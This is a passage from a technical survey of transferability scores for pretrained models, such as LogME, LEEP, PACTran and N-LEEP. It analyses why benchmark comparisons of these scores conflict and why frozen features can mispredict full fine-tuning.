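|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
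| Caltech | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Cars | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| DTD (textures) | −0.08 | −0.38 | 0.48 |
| Pets | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

LogME did best on seven of the nine datasets. On Pets it did worse than both LEEP and NCE, although You et al. claim in the text that it was consistently better than LEEP. Its main advantage is that it does not rely on ImageNet's categories, and this is clearest on textures, where LEEP and NCE had negative correlations. You et al. attribute these to the large difference between texture classes and ImageNet's categories. They did not include the H-score in the comparison, although it too needs only features and labels.

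The paper also lists every model's scores and accuracy, so readers can check the top choices. The model with the highest LogME was the most accurate on six of the nine datasets. Choosing by LogME lost an average of 0.3 percentage points of accuracy across all nine, compared with 1.0 for NCE and 1.1 for LEEP. LogME's top choice was always either Inception v3 or the 152-layer ResNet, and using Inception v3 for everything would also have lost 0.3 points on average, though nobody could have known that without fine-tuning the models. LogME also made at least one large mistake further down the list. On Aircraft, the weakest model, with an accuracy of 72.8%, had a score tied with the third-highest, above that of a model that reached 86.6%.

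In a regression experiment, the same ten models predicted the size, orientation and position of a simple shape in an image. LogME's weighted tau with the error after fine-tuning was 0.84. LogME also ranked self-supervised models perfectly, but it ranked only four on Aircraft and three on the shapes, so a random order would have a 1 in 24 and a 1 in 6 chance of being correct, respectively. For language tasks, *Evidence > Intuition* (2022) reports a positive correlation between LogME and final performance in 30 of 32 setups.

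### What it costs to treat classes as numbers

A Gaussian is a poor model of class labels. Classifiers are usually trained with the log loss (cross-entropy), which uses the probability that the head gives to the correct class. The evidence integral has no exact solution with that loss, so You and colleagues turn classes into zeros and ones. The squared error then penalises predictions that are too far on the correct side. If the target is 1, predictions of 3 and −1 receive the same penalty.

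An example shows that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a feature has the values 1, 1, 20, −1, −1, −20 and the targets are 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1. Any positive weight classifies all six examples correctly, and the log loss falls towards zero as the weight grows. But no single weight brings all six predictions close to the targets, because a weight of 1 gives a prediction of 20 for the third example and a weight of 0.05 gives 0.05 for the first. The feature's LogME is −1.354. The earlier feature, which misclassified one example in six, had a LogME of −1.332 and would rank higher.

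Another cost appears when the number of classes varies. With $K$ equally common classes, a column of targets is mostly zeros, and predicting zero for everything already gives a small squared error. For features that the head does not use at all, LogME is

$$-\frac12\left(\log\frac{2\pi}{K}+1\right)$$

This is −1.07 for two classes, −0.27 for ten and 0.88 for 100. (A log density can be positive.) More classes therefore raise the score, although they usually make a task harder. This is probably the main reason LogME ranked target tasks nearly backwards when Agostinelli and colleagues varied the number of classes.

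### PACTran: a score from a generalisation bound

*PACTran* replaces the squared error with the log loss. Its starting point is a PAC-Bayesian bound, a guarantee about the error on new data for heads drawn at random from a distribution $Q$. Let $P$ be a prior over heads chosen before seeing the data, $\hat L(Q)$ the average training loss under $Q$ and $L(Q)$ the expected loss on new data. With high probability, every $Q$ satisfies

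$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + C$$

The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution away from the prior. The number $\lambda$, often proportional to $n$, sets how much this counts, and $C$ is the same for every pretrained model. Choosing the $Q$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, and dropping $C$, leaves

$$-\frac1\lambda\log\int P(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda\hat L(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

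where $\theta$ contains the weights of the head. If $\lambda = n$ and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the integral is the evidence. So LogME, with its sign reversed, has the same form as the optimised bound for Gaussian targets. It departs from the theory by choosing $\alpha$ from the labels, since the bound requires a prior that does not depend on the data.

The paper derives three scores from this expression, and a lower value is better for all of them. PACTran-Dirichlet and PACTran-Gamma are Bayesian versions of LEEP that put a prior on the table linking source labels to target labels. They can also use the clusters from N-LEEP when a model has no source labels. PACTran-Gaussian uses a linear head on frozen features, as LogME does, and gives its weights a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$. The integral has no exact solution here, so the paper approximates the loss near its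 minimum by a quadratic:

$$\hat L(\theta_*) + \frac{\|\theta_*\|^2}{2\lambda\sigma^2} + \frac{KD}{2\lambda}\log\!\left(1+\lambda\sigma^2 h\right)$$

The weights $\theta_*$ minimise the first two terms, which are the training loss and a penalty on large weights. The third term contains $h$, the average second derivative of the loss with respect to the $KD$ weights. $h$ is small when the minimum is flat, meaning that slightly different weights would do almost as well. The third term has a similar role to LogME's flexibility penalty.

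The bound is for heads on frozen features, so its application to full fine-tuning rests on experiments.

### PACTran against LogME

The first experiment used nine target datasets and the 16 image models from Li and colleagues' study, which differ in their pretraining. The scores were computed from only 2, 5 or 10 labelled examples per class on average (and at least 20 in total). A model's true test error was defined as its lowest over 13 training runs, of which eight fine-tuned the full model and five trained only the head.

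Ten of the models have 2,048 features, two have 1,536 and four have 128. Ranking the models by number of features alone gave an average Kendall's tau of 0.481, higher than LogME reached with any amount of data. An appendix therefore repeats the comparison on the ten models with 2,048 features. The table includes two scores from trained linear heads, one based on the head's training loss (with a weight penalty) and the other on its error on a held-out half of the examples.

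| Score | All 16 models, 2 per class | All 16 models, 10 per class | Equal width, 2 per class | Equal width, 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACTran-Gaussian | 0.654 | 0.641 | 0.433 | 0.527 |
| N-LEEP | 0.401 | 0.497 | 0.275 | 0.456 |
| Linear head, held-out error | 0.374 | 0.480 | 0.301 | 0.413 |
| H-score | 0.235 | 0.313 | −0.003 | −0.059 |
| LogME | 0.149 | 0.233 | 0.335 | 0.385 |
| Linear head, training loss | 0.139 | 0.174 | 0.323 | 0.359 |

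PACTran-Gaussian's tau is about 0.4 to 0.5 higher than LogME's on the full pool but only 0.10 to 0.14 higher among models of equal width. Of the 120 model pairs in the full pool, 75 include at least one of the six narrower models. With two examples per class, the averages in the table imply that tau on those 75 pairs is about 0.79 for PACTran-Gaussian and 0.04 for LogME. Most of the difference therefore comes from how the two scores rank the narrower models, which tended to do worse after fine-tuning.

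LogME was also only slightly better than the training loss of a linear head, the kind of measure it was meant to improve on. With ten examples per class, a linear head tested on held-out examples beat LogME in both pools. This disagrees with the Caltech result of You et al., who judged heads by another measure and used a much larger dataset. Either difference could contribute to the disagreement.

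Adding the third term of PACTran-Gaussian to the first two, which alone make up the score based on training loss, raised tau from 0.139 to 0.654 on the full pool with two examples per class. But it is hard to credit the bound itself for this success. PACTran-Dirichlet and PACTran-Gamma, which the paper presents as valid bounds up to a constant, did no better than N-LEEP when they used the same clusters. The Gaussian version, which did much better, relies on a quadratic approximation and has two settings to choose, $\lambda$ and $\sigma^2$. The results in the table use fixed values that the paper does not justify. Choosing the settings by their agreement with the held-out linear head gave similar results on the full pool.

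PACTran-Gaussian's advantage was smaller in a second experiment, on answering questions about images. The pool had 108 models, from training 12 configurations of one architecture on each of nine datasets. The scores used 40, 100 or 200 examples from the target task, whose questions required outside knowledge as well as the image. The table gives Kendall's tau over all 108 models.

| Score | 40 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples |
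|---|---|---|---|
| PACTran-Gaussian | 0.451 | 0.544 | 0.582 |
| PACTran-Gamma | 0.490 | 0.544 | 0.532 |
| LEEP | 0.471 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| Linear head, held-out error | 0.430 | 0.474 | 0.528 |
| Linear head, training loss | 0.410 | 0.407 | 0.423 |
| LogME | 0.402 | 0.395 | 0.397 |

All these models were pretrained as classifiers, so LEEP could use their original heads, and it beat LogME at every sample size. LogME did not improve with more examples, while the held-out linear head rose from 0.430 to 0.528. PACTran-Gaussian had the highest tau with 200 examples, but both LEEP and PACTran-Gamma beat it with 40. It also used different settings from those in the first table.

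## Why early comparisons of the scores contradicted one another (2021–2022)

By 2022, the papers that introduced the main scores gave conflicting results about which one worked best. LEEP correlated with accuracy at least as well as NCE in 21 of the 23 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, but NCE had the higher average when You and colleagues compared the two. LogME clearly outperformed LEEP in You and colleagues' tests but did worse than LEEP in the paper that introduced GBC.

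The disagreement over NCE arose partly because Nguyen and colleagues mostly ranked target tasks and used Pearson correlation, while You and colleagues ranked source models and used weighted tau. Agostinelli and colleagues also overstate the disagreement when they write that NCE consistently outperformed LEEP in the LogME paper, where it did so on only five of nine datasets. The disagreement over LogME is harder to explain because both papers fully fine-tuned nine or ten ImageNet models of different architectures and compared the scores by weighted tau. They differed in the exact models, target datasets and training settings.

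### 715,000 experiments from 443 fine-tuning results

Agostinelli and colleagues, who had introduced GBC, measured how much the experimental setup affects comparisons of the scores. They defined an experiment as a pool of source models, a target dataset and a measure for comparing scores with accuracies. In each experiment, they ranked five scores: the H-score, LEEP, N-LEEP, LogME and GBC.

"How Stable Are Transferability Metrics Evaluations?" counts each combination of a pool of source models, a target dataset and an evaluation measure as one experiment. For image segmentation, the study trained one network on each of 17 datasets and fine-tuned it on each of the other 16, which gave 272 results. Each target dataset therefore had 16 possible source models, which can form 4,368 different pools of 11. With 17 targets and four measures (Pearson correlation, tau, weighted tau and Rel@1), this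 makes about 297,000 experiments. For image classification, the study fine-tuned 19 ImageNet architectures on nine datasets, which gave 171 results. Using every possible pool of 14 models, with nine targets and the same four measures, adds more than 418,000 experiments. By the same count, earlier papers had between one experiment (LEEP) and 500 (OTCE) on choosing a source model.

These experiments overlap heavily, since any two pools of 11 drawn from the same 16 models share at least six, and any two pools of 14 drawn from 19 share at least nine. The study still has only nine classification target datasets, so adding a tenth could change its conclusions more than adding thousands of pools.

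### How often the ranking of scores changes

To calculate the study's stability score, Agostinelli and colleagues compare pairs of experiments that differ in only one of the three components. They compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings of the five scores in each pair, then average over all the pairs. A stability of 1 means that changing the component never alters the ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones would. For example, if the H-score falls from first place to last and the other four scores keep their order, six of the ten pairs of scores stay in the same order and four are reversed, so tau is 0.2.

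| Component changed | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Evaluation measure | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of source models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Ignoring ties, a stability of 0.23 means that about 62% of the pairs of scores rank in the same order on two segmentation datasets, compared with 50% by chance. For two classification datasets, the figure is about 81%. The pool seems to matter least, but this is partly because the pools share many models.

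LEEP consistently beat LogME by weighted tau on iSAID, a dataset of aerial photographs, but consistently lost to it on SUIM, a dataset of underwater photographs. On ADE20K, a varied collection of scenes, the winner depended on which models were in the pool. Results could also depend on the measure. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, N-LEEP mostly beat the H-score by weighted tau, but the H-score often won by Pearson correlation. Because the rankings vary this much, two papers can easily contradict each other if each tests a different eight or nine datasets.

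Agostinelli and colleagues then counted how often each score came first. The table shows these win rates across all four measures and for Rel@1 alone.

| Score | Segmentation, all measures | Segmentation, Rel@1 | Classification, all measures | Classification, Rel@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME | 56% | 49% | 17% | 53% |
| N-LEEP | 4% | 2% | 73% | 30% |
| H-score | 18% | 42% | 3% | 11% |
| GBC | 13% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
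| LEEP | 9% | 2% | 1% | 2% |

N-LEEP had the highest win rate in classification and the lowest in segmentation. The segmentation models differed in their source dataset and the classification models in their architecture, so it is unclear whether the task or the type of pool caused the reversal. N-LEEP's 73% win rate also depends on the three correlation measures, by which it won between 80% and 93% of the classification experiments. LogME won more often by Rel@1, so someone who planned to fine-tune only the top-ranked model would probably have done better with LogME. Win rates also don't reflect margins, so a score that always came a close second would have a win rate of zero.

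LogME had a higher win rate than LEEP in both of the study's settings, which is evidence for LogME in the dispute between those two scores. The dispute between LEEP and NCE can't be settled from this study, because NCE was not among the five scores it compared. When Ibrahim and colleagues ranked nine image models with LEEP and NCE, the correlations differed by at most 0.014 in each of three tests. Neither LEEP nor NCE seems to have a general advantage for choosing source models.

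### Another sample of the same dataset

Replacing a target dataset changes its images, classes and size at once. In *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) changed only the sample drawn from each of eight medical-image target datasets. The candidates for each target were 12 networks with the same 18-layer architecture, one pretrained on ImageNet and the others on different medical datasets. The researchers drew random samples of several sizes, five per size, with the same class proportions, and recomputed seven scores on each sample.

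Rankings varied most on the smallest dataset, which has 546 training images of breast ultrasound, so a 5% sample contains only about 27. On samples of this size, LogME ranked the model pretrained on blood cells first four times and last once, while LEEP ranked it last every time. A paper that used a single small sample could therefore have reported that model as the best or the worst, depending on the sample and the score.

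The rankings after fine-tuning were unstable too. Claßen and colleagues tuned the training once for accuracy and once for AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. On the breast images, the model pretrained on colon tissue tied for second place by accuracy but came 11th by AUROC. The test set has only 156 images, and the four models tied for second each got four fewer right than the winner.

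Agostinelli and colleagues fine-tuned on only 150 images for most of the segmentation targets, so some of the disagreement between datasets in their study may be noise from small samples.

Claßen and colleagues also found low agreement between the scores and the candidates' rankings after fine-tuning, whether they used accuracy or AUROC. They attribute this to the medical images, but they tested no other kind of target. On some datasets, the candidates also differed little in performance. On the blood-cell images, for example, every candidate had an AUROC of at least 0.99.

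### Counting classes as a baseline

The number of classes is another source of contradictions in target task selection. In tests by Agostinelli and colleagues, LogME ranked tasks nearly backwards when the number of classes varied, and the other scores' results also depended on this number. The table gives the average weighted tau for all five scores and the baseline that only counts classes, first for tasks with 2% to 100% of a dataset's classes and then for tasks with exactly half.

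| Score | 2–100% of classes | Half of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| GBC | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| N-LEEP | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| LEEP | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Class count | 0.87 | not applicable |
| H-score | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| LogME | −0.78 | 0.46 |

Counting classes does almost as well here as scores with a weighted tau of 0.88 or 0.90, which would normally be an excellent result. As classes are added, LEEP and N-LEEP tend to fall because the label is more uncertain, GBC tends to fall because its sum covers more pairs of classes, and LogME tends to rise. When the number of classes is fixed, the weighted tau of the three leading scores drops by between 0.35 and 0.46, and LogME overtakes LEEP.

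GBC has the highest average in both columns, but with half of the classes it leads N-LEEP by only 0.02 and ranks first on one of the four datasets. LogME ranks first on two and N-LEEP on the other.

### Accuracy relative to chance

Ibrahim and colleagues had pointed out the effect of class count a year earlier. They argued that it is wrong to compare plain accuracies across tasks with different numbers of classes, because random guessing is right half the time with two classes and 1% of the time with 100. For balanced classes, they proposed relative accuracy instead:

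$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/C}{1/C} = C\times\text{accuracy} - 1$$

One comparison used 50 tasks, each with 2 to 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and trained linear heads on the frozen features of a 50-layer ImageNet network. Relative accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with LogME and −0.95 with LEEP. Agostinelli and colleagues used the same dataset but with full fine-tuning and plain accuracy, and found the opposite signs, with a weighted tau of −0.79 for LogME and 0.91 for LEEP.

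The reversal comes mostly from the factor $C$ in the formula. An accuracy of 98% on two classes gives a relative accuracy of 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96, while 70% on 100 classes gives 100 × 0.70 − 1 = 69. A perfect two-class model gets 1, which a 100-class model exceeds at any accuracy above 2%.

Relative accuracy therefore rises with the number of classes unless plain accuracy falls sharply. If accuracy fell linearly from 98% with two classes to 70% with 100, the number of classes would have a correlation of 0.99 with relative accuracy, higher than LogME's. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test the number of classes as a baseline. They reported the highest correlation, 0.98, for their H-score with shrinkage, but the H-score can be as high as $C-1$, so it also tends to grow with the number of classes.

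Dividing the gain over chance by the largest possible gain, $1 - 1/C$, would remove the factor. This gives 0.96 for the two-class example and 0.70 for the 100-class one. The harder task still has the lower value, but both are on a scale where 0 means chance accuracy and 1 means perfect accuracy.

The H-score's published results also conflict in a way that the choice of accuracy measure does not explain. Nguyen and colleagues used similar tasks from CIFAR-100, with 2 to 100 classes, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.92 with plain accuracy. Plain accuracy usually falls as classes are added and the H-score should rise, so those correlations ought to be negative. Ibrahim and colleagues found positive correlations with relative accuracy, as expected from the formula, so the two groups probably computed different quantities.

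### Unequal classes and entropy normalisation

Class balance can mislead in the same way as class count, and probably did in the tests of NCE on rare face attributes. Even if the source labels carry no information about a two-class task, changing the classes from equal in size to a 5:1 ratio raises NCE from −0.69 to −0.45 and the accuracy of always predicting the larger class from 50% to 83%.

Ibrahim and colleagues showed the effect on real images by choosing two CIFAR-100 classes at a time and varying the ratio between them. NCE, LEEP and N-LEEP all rose as the classes became more unequal. For features that the head does not use at all, LogME also rises, from −1.07 with equal classes to −0.93 with a ratio of five to one. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem in their tests on unequal classes by using the same ratio of five to one for every task.

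To correct for both class count and balance, Ibrahim and colleagues divide by the entropy of the target labels, $H(Y)$:

$$\text{n-NCE} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{NCE}}{H(Y)}$$

The normalised score is the share of the uncertainty about the target label that the source label removes. Knowing the source label cannot increase the average uncertainty about the target label, so NCE lies between $-H(Y)$ and 0, and the normalised score lies between 0 and 1. An NCE of −0.35 with two equally sized classes and one of −2.30 with 100 equally sized classes both give a normalised score of 0.5, because the source labels remove half of the uncertainty in each task. Uninformative source labels always give 0, however unequal the class sizes are.

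Ibrahim and colleagues apply the same formula to LEEP and N-LEEP, but warn that these normalised scores may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In fact they cannot. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so with LEEP's soft table

$$\mathrm{LEEP} \ge \sum_{y,z}\hat P(y,z)\log\hat P(y\mid z) \ge -H(Y)$$

The middle expression is the negative conditional entropy of the target label in that table, which explains the second inequality. The same argument applies to N-LEEP, with clusters in place of source labels.

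The normalisation had mixed results on the tasks with 2 to 100 classes. The table gives correlations with relative accuracy for two ImageNet networks.

| Score | 19-layer, original | 19-layer, normalised | 50-layer, original | 50-layer, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | −0.95 | 0.66 | −0.95 | −0.74 |
| LEEP | −0.95 | 0.66 | −0.95 | −0.73 |
| N-LEEP | −0.93 | 0.95 | −0.94 | −0.63 |

Even the positive correlations are weak evidence for the correction, although Ibrahim and colleagues present the results as support for it. Relative accuracy mostly follows the class count in these tests, so a high correlation may only mean that the normalised score rises with the number of classes. A score unaffected by class count would probably have a modest correlation here, even if it predicted the remaining differences between tasks well. Tasks that all have the same number of equally common classes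 cannot test the correction either, because $H(Y)$ is then constant and normalising the scores does not change their ranking.

### Fair comparisons between tasks

The simplest fair test gives every task the same number of classes and the same class proportions, as Ibrahim and colleagues' small balanced tasks do. On the balanced tasks from CIFAR-100, LogME's correlations with accuracy were 0.85 for the 19-layer network and 0.83 for the 50-layer one, while LEEP's were 0.65 and 0.68. On Agostinelli and colleagues' tasks with half of the CIFAR-100 classes, LogME had a weighted tau of 0.68 and LEEP had 0.30. LogME therefore did better than LEEP in both studies on this dataset when the class count was fixed, although the studies had seemed to reach opposite conclusions about these scores.

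Even with the class count fixed, no score wins on every dataset. Agostinelli and colleagues found that LEEP still beat LogME on photographs of dogs (0.70 to 0.52) and scenes (0.42 to 0.26). The choice of target dataset therefore affects which score ranks tasks better, just as it affects which ranks models better.

When tasks have different numbers of classes, a comparison can still be informative if it uses a measure of accuracy without the factor $C$ and reports how well the class count alone predicts the result. A score is then useful only if it adds predictive information beyond the class count. The earlier experiment in which GBC ranked segmentation datasets for a fixed source model needs this check, because those datasets also differ in their number of classes.

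Even a fair comparison of accuracies does not show which task gains most from pretraining, because an easy task may reach high accuracy without it. Measuring the gain requires a second model trained from scratch on each task. Nguyen and colleagues trained such models for their small tasks, where all tasks from the same dataset had the same number of classes. They grouped the tasks into five levels by LEEP score. At higher levels, the fine-tuned models caught up with the models trained from scratch sooner and, on average, ended up further ahead of them. These averages over many tasks do not show how accurately LEEP predicts the gain on any single task.

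## Why frozen features can mispredict full fine-tuning (2021–2025)

Full fine-tuning changes the features that a transferability score measures. Two ways of pretraining image models without labels show how much this can matter. A contrastive method such as MoCo v3 trains a network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of an image, typically 75% of its square patches, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels.

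*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced MAE and compared it with MoCo v3 on ImageNet after full fine-tuning. *Stare at What You See* (2022) lists the accuracies of linear heads for the same architecture.

| Pretraining | Linear head | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE | 68.0% | 83.6% |

With a linear head, MoCo v3 leads MAE by 8.7 points, but after full fine-tuning MAE is slightly ahead. In a larger network, MoCo v3 again does better with a linear head, while MAE's lead after full fine-tuning grows to 1.8 points. In *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022), a method that combines the two kinds of pretraining also trails MoCo v3 with a linear head, but leads it by 3.8% when the last block of layers is trained as well.

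In these comparisons the target dataset was also the pretraining dataset, but MAE's advantage carried over to a new task. In object detection on COCO, the larger MAE network had an average precision of 53.3, compared with 49.3 for MoCo v3. He and colleagues did not compute transferability scores, but MoCo v3 would probably have scored higher on the H-score and LogME, because both measure how well linear functions of the features fit the labels.

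### Information that a linear head cannot use

Features can contain information that no linear head can extract. Suppose a new task labels toy model A's feature vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as + and its other two, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), as −. The label is the product of the two coordinates, and no linear head can classify all four examples correctly. Both class means are zero, so the H-score and the kernel-target alignment are both 0. Yet a small extra layer could separate the classes by computing $|x_1 + x_2|$, which is 2 for the + class and 0 for the − class. N-LEEP would handle this case because it can put each example in its own cluster.

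MAE's features seem to contain a lot of information of this kind. Kaiming He and colleagues trained only the head and the last of the larger network's 24 blocks. Accuracy rose from 73.5% with a linear head alone to 81.0%, about two thirds of the way to the 84.9% of full fine-tuning. Training only half of that block gave 79.1%.

Frozen features can mispredict full fine-tuning partly because the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels. During pretraining, a second network called the decoder turns the features back into an image. A linear head on the frozen features reached 65.5% accuracy with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with an eight-block decoder. He et al. explain that a deeper decoder does more of the reconstruction, which leaves the features more abstract. Full fine-tuning can adapt the last layers, and its accuracy was almost the same with either decoder (84.8%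 and 84.9%).

"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" describes the results of linear heads and full fine-tuning as "largely uncorrelated", which is too strong. Over the 19 versions of MAE in the paper's tables, the Pearson correlation between the two accuracies is about 0.5, or 0.35 without the version that did worst after fine-tuning.

Similar gaps occur in the data that researchers use to test transferability scores. *Feature Space Perturbation* (Khoba, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracies of 12 self-supervised 50-layer networks. On photographs of aircraft, the network pretrained with InfoMin reached 12.8% with a linear head and 83.8% after full fine-tuning, while the one pretrained with BYOL reached 43.5% and 82.1%. Across the 12 networks, Kendall's tau between linear-head and fine-tuned accuracies is only 0.03 on this dataset, but 0.64 on CIFAR-10.

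Khoba and colleagues also tested a score based on linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier that uses the directions in which the class means are far apart compared with the spread within each class. The score is the average probability that LDA assigns to the correct class. On the aircraft photographs, the score's weighted tau was 0.90 with linear-head accuracy but 0.06 with accuracy after full fine-tuning. Aircraft is an extreme case, since the averages over all 11 datasets were 0.76 and 0.70, respectively.

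### How a random head distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also damage useful features, because it usually starts with a random head and changes the feature extractor's weights while the head is still wrong. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed this effect in two-layer linear networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022).

Suppose, for example, that a network has a single feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, which its head multiplies by $v$. After pretraining, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The true target is $x_1 + x_2$, which the feature already equals, so the correct head is $v = 1$. Every training example has input (1, 0) and target 1. Training a linear head on the frozen feature gives $v = 1$, which is correct for all inputs.

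Now let full fine-tuning start from $v = 0$. Since $x_2$ is 0 in the training data, $b_2$ never changes, while $b_1$ and $v$ grow together. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its initial value of 1, and training ends when $vb_1 = 1$, at $b_1 = 1.27$ and $v = 0.79$. The network fits the training data perfectly but predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1).

Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, even with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random head leaves an error on inputs that differ enough from the training data. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than training only a linear head on inputs like the training data, because it can correct the features there.

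Their remedy is to train a linear head first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the second stage would start at $v = 1$ with no error, so it would change nothing. They tested the remedy on six training datasets and ten test sets whose data differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Training | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data |
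|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear head, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On a dataset of animals, full fine-tuning moved the features by 0.0188 on average for images like the training data and by 0.0167 for shifted images. The two-stage method moved both about 20 times less. The theory predicts less movement for shifted images, but the difference here is much smaller than in the toy example, where $b_2$ does not move at all.

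Most tests of transferability scores use test data similar to the training data, and on such data the two-stage method gained only 0.6 points on average. The effect on individual datasets was larger and went in both directions. Training the head first raised accuracy on sketches from 84.5% to 91.6% but lowered it on satellite images from 56.5% to 51.8%. With or without this step, the pretrained model, images and labels were the same, so any score computed from them would also be the same.

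### Training settings that the scores leave out

The learning rate also affects how far the features move. In the toy example, the extractor and the head learned at the same rate. The table shows how the prediction for (0, 1), which should be 1, changes when the extractor learns more slowly or faster than the head.

| Extractor's learning rate, relative to the head's | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|
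| 0 (linear head) | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.62 |

Which model performs better can also depend on the size of the weight penalty. Models A and C in the discussion of kernels had the same alignment, yet A was better with a small penalty and C with a large one. Whether full fine-tuning is worthwhile can also depend on the number of training examples. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a linear head could outperform full fine-tuning with very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

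Fine-tuning settings can change how models rank by helping one and hurting another, as results from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AC-Norm*, suggest. They fine-tuned self-supervised models to outline liver tumours in CT scans and scored the overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 100. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model RPL came first of five with 65.4 and RKB+ came last with 60.0. With StochNorm, which changes the statistics used in the network's normalisation layers, RKB+ came first with 64.6 and RPL fourth with 60.1. The test set had only 15 scans, so some of this reversal may be noise.

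Benchmarks usually search for the best settings for each model, so someone who fine-tunes with a single default setting may get a different ranking.

### When fine-tuning behaves like a fixed kernel

The tangent kernel, which uses the gradients of all the weights, partly accounts for changes below the head. If it stayed fixed during training, a calculation on the pretrained network could in principle predict the fine-tuned one. In the toy example, however, the kernel value of the training example with itself, $b_1^2 + v^2$, rises from 1 to 2.24 during fine-tuning when the head starts at $v = 0$. It stays at 2 if the head starts at $v = 1$.

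In tests on 14 language tasks, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, 2022) found that fine-tuning often behaves like regression with a fixed tangent kernel if the task is phrased as predicting a missing word. For example, a film review could end with "It was ___", and the model would compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". This phrasing lets the model keep its pretrained word-prediction head, which probably helps because the model doesn't have to learn a randomly initialized head while its features change.

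The result does not cover every task, and it is weak evidence about classifiers that start with a new head. Wei and colleagues' image networks had new heads, and full fine-tuning was more accurate than the tangent kernel on CIFAR-100. The usual tangent kernel also assumes plain gradient descent, so Malladi and colleagues had to extend the theory to Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

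Where the tangent-kernel approximation works, it can replace some fine-tuning. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses regression with this kernel to estimate how much each training example contributes to a language model's predictions. But even if the kernel stayed fixed during fine-tuning, that would not justify scores based on frozen features alone, because those features make up only the head's part of the kernel.

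### Scores that try to anticipate training

Several newer methods change the frozen features, or the outputs computed from them, before computing a model's score. These changes are meant to bring the features or outputs closer to what fine-tuning would produce, without doing the training.

*Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) describes the two stages of SFDA, which Shao and colleagues published in 2022. The first stage applies Fisher discriminant analysis, a linear transformation that separates the classes in the same way as LDA. The second adds noise that makes the examples harder to classify, so a model scores high only if it can still tell the difficult ones apart. The final score is the log-likelihood of the labels.

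Late in training, the features of each class tend to shrink towards their mean, which is known as neural collapse. NCTI (2023) measures how far a model's frozen features are from this state and gives closer models higher scores. In *Occam's model*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) doubt that this is a reliable guide. They argue that collapse is a by-product of the loss function, which continues to reward moving each example towards its class centre after the boundaries between classes have settled. A model's distance from collapse may therefore have little to do with how accurate it will become.

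Their alternative adds up the average distances between examples of different classes, but irrelevant variation also increases these distances. The average is 2.4 for toy model A and 4.2 for toy model B, so the published formula gives B the higher score.

PED (potential energy decline, 2023) models interactions between the features as physical forces, moves the features towards a state of lower energy, and scores the result with an existing method such as LogME or SFDA.

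LEAD works with logits, the numbers that a head produces before they are converted to probabilities. It uses a differential equation to estimate how the logits would change during fine-tuning, and treats classes separately because some change faster than others. For very small gradient steps, the exact equation is

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \Theta(t)\,(y - p)$$

where $z$ contains the logits, $p$ the predicted probabilities, $y$ the correct labels and $\Theta(t)$ the tangent kernel at time $t$. Any shortcut therefore needs an assumption about how the kernel changes, which is the same difficulty as before.

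Khoba and colleagues' perturbation method moves the features in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. It first reduces their dimension by principal component analysis. A step called Spread then moves each feature vector $x$ away from its class mean $c$:

$$x' = x + \frac{x - c}{\|x - c\|}$$

A second step, Attract, is meant to move the classes closer together. The method then applies an existing transferability score to the altered features. The idea is that a robust model's score should fall less than a fragile model's.

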